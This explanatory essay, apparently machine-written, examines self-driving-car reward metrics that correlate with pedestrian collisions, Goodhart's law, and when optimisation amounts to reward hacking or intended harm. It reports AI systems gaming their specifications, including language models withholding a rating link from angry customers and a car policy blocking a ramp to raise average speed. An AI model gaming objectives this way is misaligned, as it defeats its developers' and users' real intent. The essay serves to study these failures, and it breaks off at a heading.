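# Driving metrics that correlate with pedestrian collisions, and whether a car that optimises one intends the harm

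## A car whose metric rises with pedestrian collisions

Software controls a self-driving car's speed and steering, and engineers usually design that software around metrics such as the length of a trip, the smoothness of the ride, or the distance covered before a human has to take over. During training or while the car is moving, the software searches for the behaviour that maximises the chosen metric. No single metric measures everything people want from a car, and some metrics also rise with things people do not want, such as collisions with pedestrians.

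Suppose a car's main goal is to raise a metric that tends to be high where pedestrian collisions are frequent and low where they are rare, and the car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Neither the correlation nor the absence of pedestrians from the goal as written settles whether the car intended the collision. A metric can correlate with collisions because both have the same cause, because the manoeuvre that raises the metric is also dangerous, because collisions themselves raise the metric, or because the metric is more or less a count of collisions. The collision plays a different part in the car's choice in each case.

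### Policies, rewards and proxies

A *policy* is the mapping from situations to actions that a driving system follows: at this speed, with a person stepping off the kerb, brake. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, define it a little more generally, as a mapping from each situation to a probability for every action, so that a policy may brake nine times in ten. The *reward function* is the rule that scores each outcome during training or planning. In reinforcement learning, where software improves a policy by trial and error, this rule gives a number for every step of a drive, and the learning procedure looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

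J(π) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

Here π is the policy, R₁ to R_T are the rewards at each step, and E is the average over all the drives the policy might produce.

Knox and colleagues list what a full reward function for driving might need to include: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and the effects on everyone outside the vehicle. Many of these are hard to measure and harder to weigh against each other. Designers therefore use a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity that a system is built to maximise in place of what its designers want.

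Proxies leave room for *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose. In a standard example, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020, *Specification gaming*). The reward function was based on the height of the red block's underside, and the learned policy raised the underside by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm. Knox and colleagues object to the term "specification gaming" because it blames the software "for correctly optimizing a flawed utility function".

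*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a more recent definition, under which an action games the specification if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under an evaluation function. The researchers gave language models eight tasks, each with a loophole. In one, a model working as a customer-service agent has to send customers a link for rating its performance, and the loophole is to withhold the link from angry customers. Every frontier model in the study used the loopholes at least some of the time in most of the tasks. When a metric tracks a harm, whether an action meets this definition depends mostly on what the developers or users intended.

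### A proxy for something good, and a proxy for harm

Writers on proxy metrics mostly worry about measures that track something good until a machine maximises them. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a few autonomous cars that help regulate traffic among human drivers. A designer might reward average speed, since higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a metric that correlates positively with the true reward, meaning what the designers actually want, over the situations and actions that an ordinary "base" policy encounters. They also consider a reward function that is the negative of the true reward. Maximising it makes everything worse, but they doubt that this should be called reward hacking (a near-synonym of specification gaming), since the function was never a good proxy.

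A metric that rises with pedestrian collisions can fall on either side of that line. Seconds saved is a reasonable proxy for a useful trip, and a designer could pick it in good faith without noticing that it also rises with collisions. A count of people struck is close to the minus-sign case. If a car scored on that count drives at a pedestrian, "specification gaming" is an odd name for it, because the car did exactly what was specified. Under the two-part definition, whether the label applies would depend on whether the developers wanted the count to go up.

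Reward functions that unintentionally favour a collision are common in research. Knox and colleagues examined ten published papers on reinforcement learning for driving, nine of which gave enough detail to compare a car that stays parked with one that sets off and crashes halfway. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. The researchers then calculated the crash rate per kilometre above which each function would score staying parked higher than driving. Even the lowest of these rates was about 2,000 times that of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine functions was for a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't matter. Presumably none of the designers wanted crashes, but they gave collisions too little weight relative to progress.

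### The crosswalk example

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian is standing in its lane. The car can *yield*, stopping until the way is clear; *proceed*, keeping its path and speed and predicting that the pedestrian will step aside; or *aim*, steering at the pedestrian. Here "aim" describes only the car's path, not a state of mind. The probability of a collision is 0 if the car yields, 0.02 if it proceeds and 0.30 if it aims. The last figure is well below 1 because people jump out of the way. Assume that the car's software has all three probabilities right.

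The versions below differ in the metric and in how it is related to collisions, so the difference between correlation and causation matters throughout. Two quantities correlate when they tend to rise and fall together, so that knowing one improves a guess about the other. Causation concerns what would happen if somebody intervened. In the simplest case, according to *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023), an action causes a harm if the harm would happen with the action but not without it. When outcomes are probabilistic, the action only has to change the chance of the harm.

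One such metric is minutes of wiper use, which an engineer might choose to reward experience in bad weather. Rain switches the wipers on and also makes roads slick and pedestrians hard to see, so months with many wiper minutes also have many collisions. Rain is a *common cause*, so a causal diagram has one arrow from rain to wiper use and another from rain to collisions. No arrow joins wiper use to collisions, because running the wipers on a dry day adds minutes and hurts nobody. The metric doesn't affect the car's choice at the crosswalk. If the car's shift has a fixed length, the wipers run just as long whichever manoeuvre it picks, so all three options tie and some other rule in the software has to break the tie. If that rule is to keep moving by default, the car proceeds.

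In the second version the metric is seconds saved. Yielding saves 0, proceeding saves 6, and aiming at the pedestrian saves 4 because leaving the straight line takes two seconds longer, so the car proceeds. The manoeuvre is now at the top of the diagram, with one arrow to the seconds saved and one to the collision, and again no arrow runs from the collision to the score. The collision is a *side effect*, a result that plays no part in why the action was chosen. If the pedestrian were on a footbridge, where a collision is impossible, the car would still drive straight on to save the same six seconds.

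Pedestrians learn to walk out in front of a car that always stops for them, and in a busy place such a car may hardly move at all, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a controller on a real vehicle that treats each meeting as a series of small games of chicken, measures everything in seconds, including crashes, and keeps a small probability of not giving way. Twenty-seven people made twenty crossings each in front of the vehicle, which had a top speed of 0.2 metres per second and a human passenger holding a cut-off switch. It hit no one. The controller counted a crash as a loss of 100 seconds, but a "crash" in the model covers an intrusion into someone's personal space as well as contact, so the figure is not a valuation of an injury. At 100 seconds per collision, the crosswalk car would still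 proceed. A 0.02 chance of losing 100 seconds takes 2 seconds off the 6 gained, which leaves 4, compared with 0 for yielding and 4 − 30 = −26 for aiming.

The third metric is the chance that the path ahead becomes clear, which an engineer might reward to keep a robot from freezing. The pedestrian leaves unprompted half the time, and a collision also clears the path. The path stays blocked only if the pedestrian neither leaves nor gets hit, so if the two events are independent and a collision has probability *p*, the score is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − *p*). That gives 0.50 for yielding, 0.51 for proceeding and 0.65 for aiming, so the car aims. In the diagram, one arrow runs from the manoeuvre to the collision and another from the collision to the clear path, while the pedestrian's own departure feeds into the clear path separately. All of aiming's 0.15 advantage over yielding comes from collisions, which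 makes the collision a *means*. Soni and Fox's vehicle differs because the threat of a collision, rather than the impact, clears the road, as pedestrians give way to a vehicle that might not stop.

The last metric counts contacts between the bumper and a human body. With at most one contact per encounter, the expected scores equal the collision probabilities, 0, 0.02 and 0.30, and the car again aims at the pedestrian. The metric and the harm are nearly the same event. They can still differ in unusual cases, such as when a pedestrian leans on a parked car's bumper, which raises the score without harm, or when the car clips someone with its mirror, which does harm without raising the score.

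Engineers sometimes write objectives that reward simulated pedestrian collisions because they want to prevent real ones. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car approaching a crosswalk and trained a second program to make it crash. That program controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It lost 10,000 points for each run that ended without a collision, plus 1,000 for each metre still separating car and pedestrian, and smaller amounts during the run for behaviour that real pedestrians and sensors rarely show. It found collisions, partly because the car's driving model ignored pedestrians who weren't yet in the road. The researchers were looking for weaknesses in a driving system, in a simulator where nobody could get hurt.

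| | Yield | Proceed | Aim | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of collision | 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 | |
| Wiper minutes (common cause) | equal | equal | equal | tie |
| Seconds saved (side effect) | 0 | 6 | 4 | proceed |
| Chance that the path clears (means) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 | aim |
| Bumper contacts (built in) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 | aim |

### What a correlation leaves out

Suppose an observer has only a log, without the diagrams. For each encounter, the log records the score on some unnamed metric and whether there was a collision. It covers a thousand encounters with ordinary drivers, who yield in half of them and proceed in the other half. About ten of the 500 encounters in which drivers proceed end in a collision.

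If the metric is seconds saved, the score is high in 500 encounters, including all ten collisions. If it is a clear path, the path clears about 505 times (250 after yielding, 255 after proceeding), including all ten collisions. If it is wiper use, and rain falls in half of the encounters and wet roads contribute to every collision, the wipers are on in 500 encounters, including all ten collisions. Nobody could tell these three logs apart by the numbers. More data of the same sort would not help, since a log of a million encounters would have the same proportions with smaller error bars.

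The bumper count is above zero in only ten encounters, and all ten are collisions. So close a fit doesn't prove that the harm is built in, because the strength of a correlation doesn't show the direction of causation. A metric that counted the car's automatic calls to the emergency services could produce the same ten out of ten, and there the collision would be a means to the call.

To do better, the observer needs more than the correlation. If the observer compared only rainy encounters, the link between wipers and collisions would disappear. Changing the manoeuvre while keeping the rest of the scene fixed would show whether collisions depend on the manoeuvre. Knowing what the metric measures would help most, but after a real crash the manufacturer may be the only party that knows.

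We learn less than we might hope from watching the crash itself. The car that clears its path and the car that counts contacts both aim, so they behave identically on this crosswalk. A collision is fifteen times as likely from a car that aims as from one that proceeds (0.30 against 0.02), but if only one car in a thousand aims and the rest proceed, about 98.5 per cent of the collisions still come from cars that were proceeding.

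Judson and colleagues built a similar case in a driving simulator, with another car in place of the pedestrian. They trained three versions of the same driving program on different reward functions. The "standard" version lost many points for crashing. The "impatient" one earned 2,000 points for finishing its trip and lost nothing for a collision, so it closely resembles the car that saves seconds. The "pathological" one earned 500 points for a collision and 50 for finishing. In the scene under investigation, another car was signalling a right turn, and all three versions entered the intersection without the right of way. The other car went straight on, and the two cars crashed. Judson and colleagues point out that the standard and pathological versions would even give the same verbal explanation, that a crash was unlikely and moving ahead brought the car nearer to its goal. The three versions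 could be told apart only by changing the scene. Under a different turn signal, for instance, the standard car could stay put while the other two still moved.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) met the same difficulty in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*. They simulated a crosswalk where a parked truck hid the pedestrian and the road was slippery. Three driving policies looked almost alike on the recorded collision, because no policy could do much to change the outcome on that road. The policies were easier to distinguish in an altered scene that gave the car more control. Formal tests for intention use such altered scenes or a causal model of the car's options.

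### Repair, prediction and blame

Anyone who has to fix the car needs to know which diagram is correct. A natural repair is to count the metric only when nobody gets hit. This works for the car that is rewarded for a clear path. Its score becomes 0.5 × (1 − *p*), which is 0.50 for yielding, 0.49 for proceeding and 0.35 for aiming, so the car yields. The same repair fails for the car that saves seconds. Proceeding now scores 0.98 × 6 = 5.88 and aiming 0.70 × 4 = 2.8, against 0 for yielding, so the car still proceeds. That car needs a penalty for collisions. At 300 seconds per collision, yielding and proceeding score the same, and the car yields only if the penalty is higher. Changing the wiper car's metric doesn't affect collisions, because they are caused by the weather and whatever else governs the car's speed in the rain. The contact counter can't be repaired, because a rule that ignores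 contacts leaves it with nothing to count.

The diagrams also predict different behaviour in places the car has not yet been. Suppose the pedestrian is standing on the pavement beside an empty road. The car that optimises for time drives past, and so does the car that optimises for a clear path, because its path is already clear. The car that optimises for contacts can still raise its count by mounting the kerb and hitting the pedestrian. A regulator who saw the clear-path and contact-counting cars behave identically at the crosswalk, and so approved or banned both, would have been wrong about one of them.

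Blame is harder to settle. Judson and colleagues quote the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked", and note that the law usually reserves its heaviest penalties for intended harm. Cano Córdoba and colleagues think it plausible that a manufacturer whose cars harm people intentionally should be held to a higher standard than one whose cars do so negligently or accidentally. Somebody also has to decide how much evidence is enough. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a later treatment of the same crosswalk, describes its cut-offs as "reasonable arbitrary choices" that all stakeholders should ideally agree on beforehand.

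The crosswalk cars do not fit neatly into these grades. The software that saved six seconds estimated a 2 per cent chance of hitting someone and went ahead. The software that cleared its path gained only through the impact, although its score gave the impact itself no value. The contact counter's score consisted of impacts, perhaps because somebody wanted them, or perhaps because somebody typed a plus sign instead of a minus by mistake. People who agree on every number in the table can still disagree about which of these cars, if any, intended the collision, and about whether "intended" applies to the car or to its makers.

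## What optimisation does to a metric correlated with collisions

The thousand crosswalk encounters in the log came from ordinary drivers who weren't trying to raise a metric. Software that searches for the highest score drives differently from them, so it produces a different log. The correlation between the metric and collisions can be weaker, stronger or the same in the new log.

A correlation of 1 means that two quantities always rise and fall together, −1 means that one always rises as the other falls, and 0 means that they show neither tendency. In the original log from the crosswalk example, wiper use, seconds saved and a clear path each have a correlation of about 0.10 with collisions, and bumper contacts have a correlation of 1. Suppose a car then maximises one of these metrics over a thousand new encounters.

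The wiper car runs its wipers in every encounter, whatever the weather, so their use no longer predicts collisions. If it otherwise drives as the people did, it still has about ten collisions. The car that saves seconds proceeds every time, so its score doesn't vary either and the correlation disappears. Its expected number of collisions doubles to 20. The clear-path car aims at the pedestrian every time and hits 300. Its path clears 650 times, including after all 300 collisions, and the correlation rises to 0.48. The contact counter also hits 300 pedestrians, and its score still matches the collisions exactly.

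| Metric | Correlation with collisions, ordinary drivers | Collisions per 1,000, ordinary drivers | Correlation once a car maximises the metric | Collisions per 1,000 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiper minutes | 0.10 | 10 | none | 10 |
| Seconds saved | 0.10 | 10 | none | 20 |
| Chance that the path clears | 0.10 | 10 | 0.48 | 300 |
| Bumper contacts | 1.00 | 10 | 1.00 | 300 |

A regulator who tracked only the correlation would see it disappear for the first two cars and might become less concerned about both, even though one of them now hits twice as many people.

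### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control outcomes. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of artificial agents, quotes his remark in full. People now usually shorten Goodhart's law to say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms, which often occur together.

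In the *regressional* variant, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. Suppose a company test-drives a hundred versions of its software, scores each by how rarely it brakes hard, and ships the winner. The best score is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, partly because the software is good and partly because it met few cyclists that week. If scores and real safety both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.6, the winner's real safety will on average be only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The company has still picked a better car than most, and *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to beat, because a statistician can correct for it. The same effect limits the harm from selecting on a bad metric. If the metric's correlation with collisions were 0.10, a winner 2.5 standard deviations above average on the metric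 would on average be only 0.25 above average on collisions.

The *extremal* variant is riskier because optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose that on city streets faster trips involve more pedestrian collisions. Software that maximises average speed and chooses its own route may take the motorway, where there are hardly any pedestrians, and the correlation reverses. This outcome is lucky, but extremal effects can just as easily make a useful metric dangerous. According to *Embedded Agency*, the change in behaviour is often sharp, with little or no warning.

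Wiper use is an example of the *causal* variant. Manheim and Garrabrant define this as the case where the "regulator", meaning whoever is optimising, takes an action that breaks the relationship between proxy and goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains more plainly that the link between the two isn't causal, so intervening on one may not affect the other.

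In the *adversarial* variant, somebody with different goals causes the collapse. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement means that the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. As Knox and colleagues point out, disengagements often prevent collisions. A safety driver who waits longer before taking over can therefore raise the miles per disengagement while lowering the miles per collision. This gives a company that wants to report a good figure a reason to hire safety drivers who wait longer.

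All four variants concern a proxy for something the designers want. When a metric correlates with something they don't want, a collapse of that correlation can be good news, as it is on the motorway. With the clear-path car, however, the correlation with collisions got stronger, because the car had found that collisions clear paths. Its designers liked clear paths because a clear path usually meant that the pedestrian had finished crossing. No driver in the log ever aimed at anyone, so from the designers' side the breakdown of that proxy is an extremal failure.

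How badly a proxy fails also depends on how large its errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the metric further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which doing so harms that goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of errors, meaning how often very large errors occur. If errors are always modest, a very high score still mostly indicates a good result, but if a few errors are enormous, it mostly indicates one of those errors. For example, a car that reports an extremely short trip across town has more probably driven over a pavement or lost its satellite signal than found a better route.

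### A good proxy that fails when maximised

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this pattern into a definition of reward hacking. The first part is their test for a proxy, a positive correlation with the true reward under a base policy such as ordinary human driving:

r = E[(R̃ − mean of R̃)/σ(R̃) × (R − mean of R)/σ(R)] > 0

Here R̃ is the proxy, R is the true reward, σ is a standard deviation, and E averages over the base policy's driving. Second, a policy π that somebody has optimised for the proxy must earn less true reward than the base policy did:

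J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

The base policy sets the bar because a designer who ends up below it would have done better to leave things alone.

They tested the definition on their traffic example, in a simulator where cars on an on-ramp try to merge onto a busy highway and a standard model of human driving controls most of the vehicles. The true reward is the negative of the average commute time, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. The base policy was a neural network trained to imitate the human model. Under that policy, higher speeds correlated with shorter commutes, so average speed met the first part of the definition.

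When the researchers maximised average speed, the car on the ramp stopped and stayed there, blocking the cars behind it. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so average speed rose, but the people on the ramp never got to work. Over five training runs, this policy's median true reward was −57,380, compared with −2,280 for the base policy and −930 for a policy trained directly on commute times. Nobody is hit in this simulation, and the harm is delay. Average speed rises because the ramp's cars stay off the highway, and the delay to the people in them adds nothing to it.

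The merging task comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens as the optimiser gets stronger. They trained neural networks of many sizes on nine flawed reward functions, four of them for traffic. The true objective in the traffic tasks combined short commutes with gentle acceleration. One of the four flawed rewards put too little weight on acceleration, and another put too little on lane changes. A third replaced commute time with average speed. The fourth measured speed only near the merge, much as a city that monitors only its highways might push congestion onto local streets.

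Putting too little weight on acceleration did not lower the true reward. With each of the other three proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, dropping abruptly at a threshold the researchers call a *phase transition*. When the proxy was average speed, smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. An engineer who had tested only a small network would have seen the car merge and had no trend from which to predict that a larger network would stop it. The true reward also dropped when the researchers let the software choose its acceleration in smaller steps, while the proxy stayed roughly level.

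Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies automatically, by comparing each one's actions with those of a small trusted network. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. On the average-speed version of the merging task, three detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 per cent. The best result on any traffic task was 89 per cent, and every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task.

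The two groups disagree about the sign of the correlation in nearly the same experiment. Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher average speed correlated with better commutes. Pan and colleagues compared whole runs by policies from early and late in training and found a negative correlation, the only one among the settings they tested. Their true reward also counted acceleration, which may account for part of the difference. But neither group of policies drove like a person, because the early ones had hardly begun to learn and the late ones were blocking the ramp. The correlation depends on the way of driving as well as the metric, so a figure measured on human drivers may have the wrong sign for the software that replaces them.

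### Metrics that rise with collisions and still count as proxies

A metric can correlate positively with both the true reward and collisions, because most driving involves no collision. The crosswalk example shows this once it includes empty crossings. Suppose nine crossings in ten are empty. Ordinary drivers go straight over the empty ones and save six seconds. At the occupied ones, they yield nine times in ten and otherwise proceed. Let the true reward be seconds saved minus 1,000 for each collision. This penalty is arbitrary, except that it exceeds the 300 at which yielding and proceeding tie. Proceeding at an occupied crossing is then worth 6 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −14 on average, and the ordinary drivers' true reward is 0.9 × 6 − 0.01 × 14 = 5.26 per crossing.

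For these drivers, every collision comes with six seconds saved, a clear path and a bumper contact, so all three metrics still rise with collisions, but they differ in how they relate to the true reward.

| Metric | Correlation with true reward, ordinary drivers | True reward per crossing once maximised | Collisions per 10,000 crossings | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary drivers) | | 5.26 | 2 | |
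| Seconds saved | 0.64 | 4.00 | 20 | yes |
| Chance that the path clears | 0.85 | −24.2 | 300 | yes |
| Bumper contacts | −0.75 | −24.2 | 300 | no |

Seconds saved is a decent proxy by this standard, but the car that maximises it does worse than the people it replaced, with ten times as many collisions, so it is reward hacking. The clear-path car is also reward hacking, and its metric looked even better beforehand. The contact counter drives exactly as the clear-path car does and has the same very poor true reward, but the definition excludes it because its metric was never a proxy for anything good.

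The label therefore doesn't help much in deciding whether a car intends the harm. It applies both to a car that hits people as a side effect of hurrying and to one that hits them to clear the road, but not to one whose score consists of hitting them. The definition compares outcomes with a baseline, regardless of the part the collision plays in the choice of manoeuvre.

### Keeping the car close to ordinary driving

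The ramp-blocking policy did something that human drivers hardly ever do, and Laidlaw and colleagues built their remedy on that fact. They subtract a penalty from the proxy that grows as the car's behaviour departs from the base policy, a technique known as *regularisation*. The software then maximises

J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²

where χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. To compute it, take each combination of situation and action, square its share under the new policy, divide by its share under the base policy, add up the results and subtract 1. The theory sets λ at σ(R̃) × √(1 − r²), so a proxy with a higher correlation needs a smaller penalty. They also prove that if a policy beats the base policy on this penalised score, it beats it on true reward as well.

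In the traffic simulator, the best version of the penalty gave a true reward of −1,150. This halved the base policy's loss and closed about five sixths of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Penalties of the type used to train language models, which compare only the actions taken in each situation, did nearly as well, at −1,290 and −1,330, but they failed to improve on the base policy in a simulation of insulin dosing. Small changes to each action can add up to a very different situation. For example, a car that brakes a little later than people do throughout its approach can arrive at a crosswalk at a speed no ordinary driver would reach.

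The result depended heavily on λ, the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.00001 the median true reward was −54,350, and the ramp was presumably blocked. At 0.00004 it was −1,150, and at 0.0002 it fell to −1,850, closer to the human model. The researchers found the best setting by looking at the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy usually can't do. The formula for λ is similarly hard to use, because it requires r, the proxy's correlation with the true reward.

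At the crossings, this penalty rules out aiming. Ordinary drivers never aim, so the calculation divides by zero and the penalty is infinite. When the metric is seconds saved, proceeding at every crossing would raise the average score from 5.46 to 6, a gain of 0.54. With r at 0.64, λ is 1.32 and the penalty is 1.25, which is more than the gain. The penalty also exceeds the gain for any smaller step in that direction, so the car ends up driving exactly like the people in the log. It proceeds at one occupied crossing in ten and has two collisions per 10,000 crossings, as they did. The penalty stops the optimiser from making things worse than the base policy, but it also discourages more careful driving, because yielding more often would lower the score and incur a penalty too.

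### Checking a reward function before anyone trains on it

Knox and colleagues examined reward functions without training anything. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them closely, and proposed eight sanity checks. Failing one of the first five indicates a flaw, and failing one of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | What the review found |
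|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | points for behaviour that usually leads to good driving, instead of for good outcomes | 13 of 19 papers shaped rewards |
| Preference order | one trip scores higher than another that people agree is better | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same | 9 of 9 laxer than drunk teenage drivers |
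| Learnable loopholes | trained cars show bad behaviour that the reward encourages | one mild case, a racing car that hugged the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | something people care about has no effect on the score | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | two terms measure the same thing, such as collisions and repair costs | no count |
| Trial-and-error design | designers adjust the reward until the trained car looks right | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
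| Incomplete description | the paper omits part of the problem it set | 9 of 10 |

Reward shaping is the check most relevant to correlated metrics. The reward functions in the papers penalised cars for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel, and rewarded them for overtaking. The behaviour each term encourages may go with good driving most of the time. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

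The indifference point takes a little arithmetic. Consider three trips: one that succeeds, one that goes well until a crash halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. If the crash scores lowest and success highest, there is some probability of success, *p*, at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected score:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

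One of the reward functions came from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. It subtracts 0.01 points for every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed a path of 20 metres that takes four seconds. A successful crossing then scores 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8, and a crash halfway scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. Staying put until the 20-second limit scores −1. Setting off and staying put have the same expected score when the probability of success, *p*, is 9.1/10.9, or 0.8349, so setting off scores higher even if nearly one attempt in six ends in a crash. That is about five successful crossings for each crash, or one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

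The strictest of the nine belonged to LeTS-Drive (2019), a system for driving through crowds, which deducts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle at *v* metres per second. Its indifference point is 1.02 kilometres per collision. That result follows from a crash score of about −2,342, which the formula as stated gives, and not from the −515.71 in the published working. Drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash about 2,000 times less often, so their rate must be around one collision per 2,000 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimated that rate by multiplying the risk for drivers of that age by 37, so the age group as a whole has around one collision per 75,000 kilometres.

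The collision penalty would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000 for the intersection car to stay put unless it could drive at least as safely as the drunk teenagers. Designers have a reason to avoid such a large penalty, because a car that has barely begun to learn crashes constantly and may learn, correctly, that it shouldn't move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

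They also suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, so that nobody has to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of a statistical life, which it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, was $11.6 million. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, one death is equivalent to about two billion seconds of passenger time. Even if only one collision in a thousand were fatal, deaths alone would add a penalty of about two million seconds per collision, far more than the 300 seconds needed to make the crosswalk car yield.

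None of the nine reward functions gave points for the crash itself. The seven that scored a crash above staying parked did so because of the points the car gained, or avoided losing, while it was moving. In the original reward function for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, each metre of progress added one point, and Knox and colleagues estimate that a complete wreck subtracted 0.00002. In the terms of the crosswalk example, crashes under these functions are mostly side effects that are penalised too little.

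A collision can serve as a means even when the reward function penalises it. In a 2020 reward function by Wang and colleagues, a car loses points every second that its speed falls short of a desired speed, while a collision deducts 50 points and ends the run. If the desired speed stays at 60 kilometres per hour, a car that stands still for the full six minutes finishes on −3,711. A car stuck behind something that will never move would therefore lose far less by running into it straight away, and the crash would be a means of stopping the losses. However, the software could also avoid these losses by lowering its desired speed. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the papers, perhaps because designers had caught them by trial and error.

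### Driving rewards since 2025

Many of the habits that Knox and colleagues criticised persist. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on reward design. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists rewards for heading in the right direction and steering smoothly. It also lists small bonuses for each moment without a collision, which a parked car can collect indefinitely.

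*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes adjusting a car's reward by trial and error. The researchers first rewarded the car for every second it kept moving. It learned to avoid collisions but drove more cautiously than they wanted, so they switched to rewarding high speed, alongside a separate penalty for collisions. They also added a small reward for keeping to the right-hand lane, because the car kept switching between equally safe lanes. Each change fixed a problem the researchers had noticed, but that doesn't show whether the new balance between speed and collisions is acceptable. The indifference calculation would be one way to check.

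When a car is penalised for collisions and rewarded for nothing else, its best strategy is often to stay still. *DriveMind* (2025) compares its own method with older ones, including two whose only signal is a collision penalty, and one of those two settled on speeds close to zero. A third method, which rewarded smoothness and included large safety penalties, gave a comfortable ride but was often overly cautious. Such cars score well on collisions but are poor transport, which helps to explain why designers keep adding rewards for speed and progress.

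In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) reduce the reward to one main term, the share of the route the car completes. A traffic infraction either ends the run or scales down that share. They report that PPO, a common learning algorithm, failed on a popular reward that sums many terms when it learned from larger batches of experience, but kept working or even improved with the simpler reward. The same method was the best learning-based approach on nuPlan, another driving benchmark.

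This design removes the odd incentive in Wang and colleagues' function, because a car that can only gain points by moving, and never loses any by waiting, can't save points by ending the run early. Any reward built purely this way still has problems. A trip that crashes halfway keeps some credit for the distance covered, so it scores higher than staying parked unless the designer adds a further penalty. And where a collision simply ends the run, the car loses only the points it would have earned on the rest of the route. That loss shrinks from nearly all the points at the start to almost none ten metres from the destination.

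Other researchers are giving up on writing the reward by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes systems that learn the weights from expert drivers or use language models to help construct the reward. One of them, Gen-Drive, trains a model to score driving scenes, using pairs of scenes that an AI system for images and text has helped to rank. A learned score of this kind is still a proxy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which deals with learned rewards in general, splits one into two parts:

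r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here *q* is the real probability that people would find the result acceptable, *s* is a feature that happened to correlate with acceptable results in the training data, and α is the weight on *q*. The paper's appendix gives an example in which training on such a reward lowers the true rate of acceptable results, even though the reward looked predictive before training.

In driving, *s* might be the smoothness of the ride, since good drivers are usually smooth. Suppose α is 0.6 and a pedestrian steps out. Braking hard has a 0.9 chance of being acceptable and a smoothness of 0.2, which gives 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. Gliding past has a 0.7 chance of being acceptable and a smoothness of 0.9, which gives 0.42 + 0.36 = 0.78, so the car glides past.

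## Aims, means and foreseen side effects

A driver can know that an action may hurt someone without intending the injury. Most philosophers explain this by looking at the driver's reasons for acting. This also helps distinguish the crosswalk cars from one another, including the two that aim at the pedestrian.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three senses of "intention": a plan for the future, the purpose with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. One can occur without the others. Suppose a man earns his wages by pumping water into a house's cistern and carries on after learning that the water is poisoned. On this view, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to harm anyone. For the crosswalk cars, the main question is what purpose the choice of manoeuvre was meant to serve.

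### The question "Why?"

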